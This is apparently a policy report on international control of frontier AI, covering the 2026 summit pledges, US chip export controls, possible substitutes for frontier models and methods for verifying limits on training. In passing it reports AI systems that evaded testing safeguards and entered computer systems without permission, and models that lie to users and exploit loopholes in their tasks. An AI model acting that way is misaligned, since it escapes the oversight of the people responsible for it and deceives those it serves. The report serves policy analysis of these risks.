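On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The signatories cited AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission.

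They asked companies to accept mandatory safety testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The call is a pledge to seek these measures. It does not define the thresholds or oblige even its signatories to require the testing.

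Eight days later President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline. It does set deadlines, which the summit texts mostly lack. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce controls to stop their models from gaining unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance.

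French President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies on 9 November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a joint text. Libnanews (2026), relaying the French presidency, reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. Their tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and the less sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Stubb supported the text, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

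In early December, King Charles III presented another set of principles to executives from most of the same companies at Buckingham Palace. The principles included shared responsibility for foreseeable harm, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they were not meant to shape regulation.

### The channel between the United States and China

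In late September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

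The summaries left out details that such a channel would need to work. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Before the November talks, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to cover incident warnings and ways of testing models before release.

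Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent stressed afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese state media described Xi's position more broadly, with Global Times reporting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that he urged both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They have also not said which operations count as major. Few commanders would want to start a major operation without a human decision, so the promise probably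 restricts neither country much.

### What the governments want

The United States opposes international authority over AI. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The White House also planned to press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina that month adopted principles meant to speed up innovation and investment (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). In their statement, they also warned against overly strict rules.

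American officials do sign agreements that suit their aims. On 15 November the United States and nine partners adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the supply chains behind AI from theft, smuggling and economic pressure but sets no limits on models. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined it, although their leaders had also endorsed the September call. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany and the European Commission were expected to follow. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

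China says it wants global rules made through the United Nations. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times. He also said every country should be free to choose its own AI suppliers. China did not endorse the September call, and a consensus requirement would let it block any rule it disliked. Its position is more favourable to a treaty than the American one, but it does not show that China would accept a burdensome limit on its own developers.

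The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer AI in Europe, and it places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed the September call. Scholars disagree over whether the EU's rules will become a worldwide standard. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that they won't, which is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. The argument that they will is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

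Most of the states behind the September call have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, the kind of treaty that preceded the Montreal Protocol. Schwab and colleagues found that in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires a developer to evaluate its models. A government that hesitates to impose this duty on foreign companies may still support an international rule, because companies could not avoid it by favouring other markets.

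Britain did not join the September call and hopes to broker a G20 agreement when it hosts the group's summit in November 2027. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out principles that include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was highly uncertain. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), he acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the 2027 summit. G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami later in December 2026, but Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, reported that nobody expected a major step there.

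### Why most of these texts are pledges

The substitutes view explains why there is no binding limit on building or releasing frontier models, since a country that gave up a more capable model would have no obvious replacement for it. But governments have also declined to make incident reporting or audits binding, though both cost little compared with training a model. Six companies have already promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The United States objects to international authority over AI, and cheaper compliance would not remove that objection.

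None of the texts restricts trade with states that stay out or pays reluctant states to join. The United States has strong trade leverage through its control over advanced chips, but uses it to keep China behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Joining a safety agreement would not have exempted China from those rules, so they gave it no reason to join. As in the shipping talks, a state with great market power is among the opponents of a binding rule. The September call did include a request for wider access to scientific expertise and to trusted ways of evaluating models. Such help could take the place of payment in persuading poorer countries to join.

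Trump gave a reason that fits the verification view. After the September summit he said he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", and that a leader in the field does not open its technology to a rival. His reasoning is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, add that private companies hold most of the information about what models can do. Governments would therefore need access to their own developers before they could check one another's. But secrecy explains the lack of strict limits better than the lack of legal force, since the Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding even though it has no inspections.

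The participation figures are consistent with the view that pledges work better than treaties. The number of states and organisations endorsing a summit text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and both the United States and China endorsed the latest one. The American president could also agree to all of this without the Senate's approval. Defenders of pledges also expect governments to promise more as they learn, but there is less evidence for this. The ministers in Seoul planned to define thresholds of severe risk, but two years later the September signatories were still asking for an institution that could act on such thresholds. The companies' promises have meanwhile become more exact, and the White House deadlines at the end of December and January will give an early indication of whether the companies keep them.

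## Whether substitutes or chip supply could change the incentives on AI

When governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, chemists had already identified molecules that might replace them. Nobody has yet identified a comparable substitute for frontier AI, but researchers have proposed several kinds of system that might provide some of its benefits with less danger. If one of them works well enough, states would give up less by accepting a limit on frontier AI. Otherwise, a treaty would need to offer another incentive, most likely access to advanced chips, which only a few companies supply.

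### What might replace frontier AI

Nobody has measured how much of the benefit each candidate would keep, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Benefit it would keep | Who would profit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, each built for one kind of task | Most of it in fields such as weather forecasting, little in programming or office work | Specialist companies more than today's leading developers |
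| Systems that answer questions but do not act | Much of the scientific benefit, less of the benefit of delegating work | Unclear, since customers are paying for systems that act |
| General systems shown to be safe | Nearly all | The largest developers, which can best afford the testing |
| Today's models, without more capable successors | What AI already does, but not the gains that investors expect | Companies that build products on existing models |

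The evidence is best for narrow systems. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins from their chemical sequences, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. GenCast, a weather model from the same company, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of the measures its developers tested. Neither works outside its field, whereas businesses pay for frontier models largely because one model can write software, answer customers and summarise contracts. Replacing that model would take many separate systems, each with its own data and engineers. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, since a model that designs useful proteins might also design a toxin.

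*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, traces these risks to agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions in the world. It proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which does not act. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other part answers questions by averaging over those theories.

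Suppose someone asks an AI whether another AI's plan would cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has an 80% probability of being right, the chance of harm is 1%. Under a rival theory, which has a 20% probability, it is 60%. Weighting the two estimates by these probabilities gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12.8%. A safeguard that blocks any plan with more than a 5% chance of harm would stop this one, but a system that used only the more probable theory would let it through.

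The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the result, and the system's safety depends on how good that approximation is. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build Scientist AI, with about $30 million, which is very little by the industry's standards. A user could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step would best achieve a goal and having ordinary software carry out the answers. A treaty that allowed Scientist AI would therefore have to restrict what people connect to it.

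General systems shown to be safe would come closest to the CFC case. The leading developers would keep their product and might welcome a rule that shut out cheaper, less careful rivals, much as DuPont did. But there is no way to show that a system is safe. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting the numbers inside it, whereas a chemist could see from an HFC's formula that it contained no chlorine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts to stop them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is among the most pessimistic groups in the field, but the UK AI Security Institute's record of agents acting against real systems during tests supports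 this narrower point about current models.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose a halt on more capable systems while people keep using the existing ones. Today's models work, but it is unclear whether governments and investors would settle for them. They might be more willing to if businesses are still learning to use these models, because better products could then bring gains for years without better models.

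### What restraint would cost

Far more money is at stake with AI than with CFCs. The Financial Times calculated after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly ten times what the EPA expected CFC controls to cost the United States in total. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year.

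These figures do not measure the cost of restraint. If a treaty limited new models, companies could still use their data centres to run existing ones, and investors could put unspent money elsewhere. But part of the investment makes sense only if models keep improving, so a limit would probably lower share prices well before it reduced revenue. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would be costly to industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead.

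The larger loss is the growth that better AI might have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs that growth against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. It should continue while the extra income from another year outweighs the added risk of extinction. How long that is depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

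| Value of extra income | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much well-being as the last | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After about 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Both rows are for people who value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. In the second case, even unlimited income would justify a one-off risk of at most about 14%. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more danger if AI cures diseases, because they are trading one risk of death for another. In a 2025 follow-up, he concluded that spending at least 1% of national income a year (about $300 billion for the United States) to reduce the risk would usually be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

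Jones treats society as a single decision-maker, which leaves out free-riding. Suppose instead that two countries are developing frontier AI. Each gains 4 from its own development, which also creates a danger that leaves each country worse off by 3. If both go ahead, each ends up with 4 − 6 = −2, so both would be better off if both stopped. But whatever the other does, a country gains 4 − 3 = 1 by going ahead.

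A safe substitute changes this if it is worth more than 1, which means it keeps more than a quarter of the benefit. A government that puts the danger at only 1 will want a substitute that keeps more than three-quarters. So will a government that puts the danger at 3 but expects weaker AI to leave it with a military disadvantage of 2. Stronger evidence of danger reduces the share of the benefit that a substitute has to keep.

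### From lithography machine to accelerator

Developers train frontier models on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations at once. Making an accelerator takes several steps, most of which very few companies can do. The shares below are estimates for 2025 by the research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy.

| Step | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | A machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
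| Fabrication | A factory turns the silicon into processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 70% of contract chipmaking and nearly all leading accelerators |
| Memory | Factories stack memory chips that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix (South Korea), with more than half; Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | A plant joins the processor and memory on one base | Mostly TSMC |
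| Design and sale | A company designs the accelerator and pays others to make it | Nvidia (United States), with most sales outside China; also Google and AMD |
| Computing services | Data centres rent out the finished machines | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about 60% of the cloud market |

The lithography machine is probably the hardest part to copy. Its light source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and exceptionally smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light onto the silicon. ASML and its partners took about two decades to go from early research to mass production. A factory without EUV machines can use older ones to print a layer in several passes, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

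The United States directly controls only part of this chain and reaches the rest through a rule that covers chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, still applies this rule worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an advanced chip stays under American control even after a foreign company builds it into a server. A lasting trade measure would still need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and Japan makes much of the other equipment and the chemicals.

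### How a treaty could make access depend on joining

Several proposals for an AI treaty rely on this concentration. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining export controls with caps on chip production and licences for buyers, because governments can act at these points before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and impose economic sanctions if more pressure were needed.

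The supplier states would agree to license exports to any party that kept the treaty's limits and to refuse everyone else. They would need a similar rule for cloud services, or an outsider could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS wrote much of this cloud rule in November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. A treaty could use nearly the same text, replacing the list of restricted countries with "countries outside the treaty".

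That substitution would reverse the rule's effect on incentives. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban stopped applying to a state once it joined, and members could also trade with an outsider that proved it was keeping the limits. American controls deny China the best chips whatever it agrees to about AI. Suppose a country gains 5 from access to chips and loses 3 by keeping a treaty's limits, ignoring any benefit from the treaty itself.

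| Chip policy | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Only members get chips | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| The country never gets chips | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
| The country always gets chips | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 |

The country joins only if its access to chips depends on joining. Refusing all sales would leave it with less computing power than allowing them all, but under either policy it loses 3 by joining. The American debate over whether to sell China more chips or none is therefore about something other than China's incentive to join.

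The United States has come closer to offering other countries conditional access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips most of them could buy. A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

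The November rule applies a similar idea to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which now need licences for advanced chips. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider factors including how well each country controls its own exports and how closely it works with BIS on enforcement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that, a few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington can evidently use chips to reward good conduct, but so far the conduct it wants is help in keeping chips from China.

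Offering China the same kind of bargain would be much harder. The parties to the Montreal Protocol lost nothing by letting a new member buy refrigerators, but AI chips can also have military uses, and they keep working for years after a buyer breaks a promise. Renting out computing power is safer for the supplier, who can cut off access the same day. But that makes it less attractive to China, whose companies would depend on a rival's permission and might have to show that rival what they were doing.

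### American controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As of November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over US*, Nvidia may sell two older chips, the H20 and H200, to vetted Chinese companies, with a 25% tariff on eligible chips, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the older generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped these sales, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent.

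Chinese companies had also been renting chips they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed International filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The November rule, in force since the 19th, is meant to end this. It applies once restricted companies get more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip performance, from one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

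The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner needs a licence. Centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently on the premise that it needed new legislation. A company that lost business could cite this in court to argue that BIS lacks the authority. The administration was also divided. BIS's announcement (2026) said the Treasury and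 the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end.

### China's own chips

Chinese chipmakers are quickly replacing Nvidia in China. The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, or 34%, down 44% in units from a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28%. Four other Chinese makers had between 3% and 7% each, and nine of the 11 that IDC follows shipped more than the year before.

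Huawei claims it has since overtaken Nvidia in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures, but if Nvidia's halt continues, the claim will soon be true. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole home market.

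Counting chips makes China look closer to self-sufficiency than it is, because one accelerator may do several times the work of another. IDC's figures cover shipments and don't compare performance. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that its chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and the company compensates by linking large numbers of them. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, similarly distinguishes the market as a whole from the most demanding work.

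Even so, output is growing. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, cites a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83%. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue in the third quarter. The memory maker CXMT's revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, though part of the increase came from a worldwide shortage that pushed up prices.

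Chinese chipmakers still lack working extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Huawei hopes that by 2031 a new way of arranging circuits will let it match the transistor density that other chipmakers expect from a much finer manufacturing process. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. Its sources said the government wanted the machine to produce chips by 2028, but that 2030 was more realistic.

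### How strong the lever is

Chinese companies' efforts to get chips are the best evidence that chips still matter to China. The companies rented chips abroad, and American officials say that some trained models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a new study that found numerical traces of Blackwell hardware in leading Chinese models, which would support the officials' claim. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

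For now, a country outside a treaty also could not simply switch from Nvidia to Huawei. Xu says that Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it cannot meet demand at home. Control over chip supply therefore gives strong leverage over countries that want to build large data centres but cannot make chips. It could keep a new frontier developer from appearing in one of them, which would matter if the United States and China ever agreed to limit their own development.

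Chip controls give the least leverage over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States cannot credibly threaten to cut off its own chips, so the controls do nothing to bring it into a treaty. China still depends on foreign chip technology, but less and less, partly because of the controls. They guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise prefer Nvidia, and they give the government a reason to fund alternatives. But they also slow China by denying it the machines it needs to make better chips, so their net effect on how soon it catches up is uncertain.

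China can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in response to tighter chip controls. In April 2025 it put seven rare earth elements under export control after new American tariffs. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

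A truce has kept the mineral ban on hold since November 2025. China said the new chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that general licensing and a ban on sales to the American military remain in place. The extension suggests the threat of retaliation does more to restrain both sides than to prevent new controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing would rather rely on its relationship with Trump than lose the truce.

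Retaliation might even help an agreement that both countries wanted. In Barrett's analysis, a treaty needs a credible punishment for leaving it. The United States could withhold chips if China broke the limits, and China could withhold minerals if the United States did. But both already use these threats in disputes over tariffs and technology, and a government already subject to these restrictions for another reason has less to lose by breaking a treaty.

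The suppliers' interests are another weakness. The Montreal trade ban protected chemical companies' markets, but Nvidia loses customers when Washington restricts exports, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned against the controls. He resigned in November but returned on the 23rd with Trump's help. Pressure for stricter controls may grow when a new Congress takes office in January. Democrats have signalled that they will push to tighten controls on high-end chips, which would make the chips harder to offer as a reward.

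Two developments would weaken the leverage that comes from controlling chip supply. If a Chinese company trains a model close to the frontier entirely on Chinese chips, and others do the same at a similar cost, denying China foreign chips will no longer hold it back much. If Chinese factories get a working extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, they will also be able to supply chips to countries outside a treaty. In the meantime, the February deadline for overseas data centres is an early test of whether Washington can control rented computing power.

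None of this would show whether China would accept limits on AI in return for chips, because no American government has made the offer. The United States has little reason to trade away its lead if it expects that lead to last, and Trump has said as much. If it expected China to make its own frontier chips by about 2030, it would have a reason to bargain while China still needed American chips.

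## Whether limits on frontier AI could be verified

If the United States offered China chips in return for limits on AI, each government would want evidence that the other was observing the limits. Training a model releases no gas that a distant station could measure, and the finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Nearly every proposal for checking an AI agreement therefore starts with the chips, which are physical, expensive and needed in large numbers.

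### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four claims that a government would have to prove:

- It trained and used its declared models in the way it says it did.
- Those models have the properties the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test.
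- Its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A government that meant to cheat would lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors would notice a lie about any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. The whole system then has a 40% chance of catching a careful cheat. Adding a second, independent method of finding hidden sites, with the same 40% success rate, would raise that chance to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). This is why Baker and colleagues want several methods for each claim.

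*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whether they need little or no cooperation from the inspected country, access to its sites, or rules about the hardware itself. The table below covers the main ones, and its last column is a judgement based on the published research.

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | State in late 2026 |
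|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and factory records | Who owns advanced chips, and where they are | Customers, orders and locations | Usable for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Little | Usable |
| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are present and switched off | Layout, equipment and some of the work | Usable if the host agrees |
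| Records that inspectors can recheck | Whether training happened as declared | Data and models, unless a sealed facility does the checking | Research |
| Sensors and network devices | Signs of undeclared work | Little, if the design is sound | Designs and early tests |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Which code a chip ran | Little in principle, much if the chip has a hidden flaw | Some features on sale, others years away |

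### Counting the chips

A register would record each advanced chip at the factory and track it to the data centre where it is installed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could already do this for new chips because so few companies make them. A treaty could also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had identified the locations of far fewer chips, only 15% of the total, but it had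 looked only for the largest data centres.

A register would also need records from Chinese factories, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover the chips that Huawei and its Chinese rivals make. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's records. Each country would have to tell the other its chipmakers' output, which both treat as a strategic secret, and the locations of any military data centres.

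### Finding the data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a big site needs a lot of cooling equipment. At about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, this equipment is noticeably large for a modest-sized building. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

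Electricity records can show which sites use a lot of power steadily, but these include smelters and cryptocurrency mines as well as AI data centers. The records can help inspectors decide where to look, though inspectors can get them only if the utilities cooperate.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. Their estimates come from public information, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

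How much this weakness matters depends on the limit that a treaty sets. Published proposals would ban training runs above amounts that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose each H100 completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. A site would then reach each limit after the following time:

| Limit on one training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
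|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Only an enormous site could break a limit of 10²⁷ operations within a year. But a site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, and it would be a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose uses the 10²⁴ limit, so their draft treaty cannot depend on satellites. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence and informants to find unregistered chips. This is much more intrusive than watching large data centres from space, and it would affect many universities and small companies.

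### Checking what a data centre is doing

Once a site is known, the simplest check is to station people there. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that any chips meant to be off have no power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often take their place. As a last resort, a treaty could require its parties to shut a site down, which needs no new technology. But companies want to keep serving customers, so much of the research is about showing what chips in use are doing.

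Data centre staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the quickest methods to set up, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how loyal staff are to their employer or government. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after many years.

Records of past computation could provide firmer evidence. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave the first detailed design for checking an AI agreement this way (Chinchilla was a language model from Google's DeepMind). It works in four steps:

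1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of a model that is in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer matches each saved copy to a transcript.
4. The two sides rerun part of the training to see whether the transcript really leads to the saved copy.

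Inspectors would need to recheck only a small sample of records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records. Rerunning the work is harder than it may seem, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors would need to know how large a difference can occur without cheating.

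The transcripts contain a developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, the developer would first give inspectors only a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but any change to the file changes the hash, so the developer cannot swap in a different file later without being detected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rival governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The developer would send the real files there, and computers would compare them with the hashes and run the agreed tests. The other government would learn only the results. Its tests could also stay secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself reveal some of that knowledge.

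Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would produce such hashes for everything entering or leaving a data centre. It uses optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without processing it, so the inspected side can see exactly what the inspectors receive. The device would not need a processor that both sides trust. It remains a design, and it assumes that guards can make sure the data centre has no other outside connection. It would not prevent undeclared work, but would make it harder to get the results out.

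A cruder method measures how much electricity a chip draws, which reveals almost nothing about the AI model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it for 23.4 hours. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

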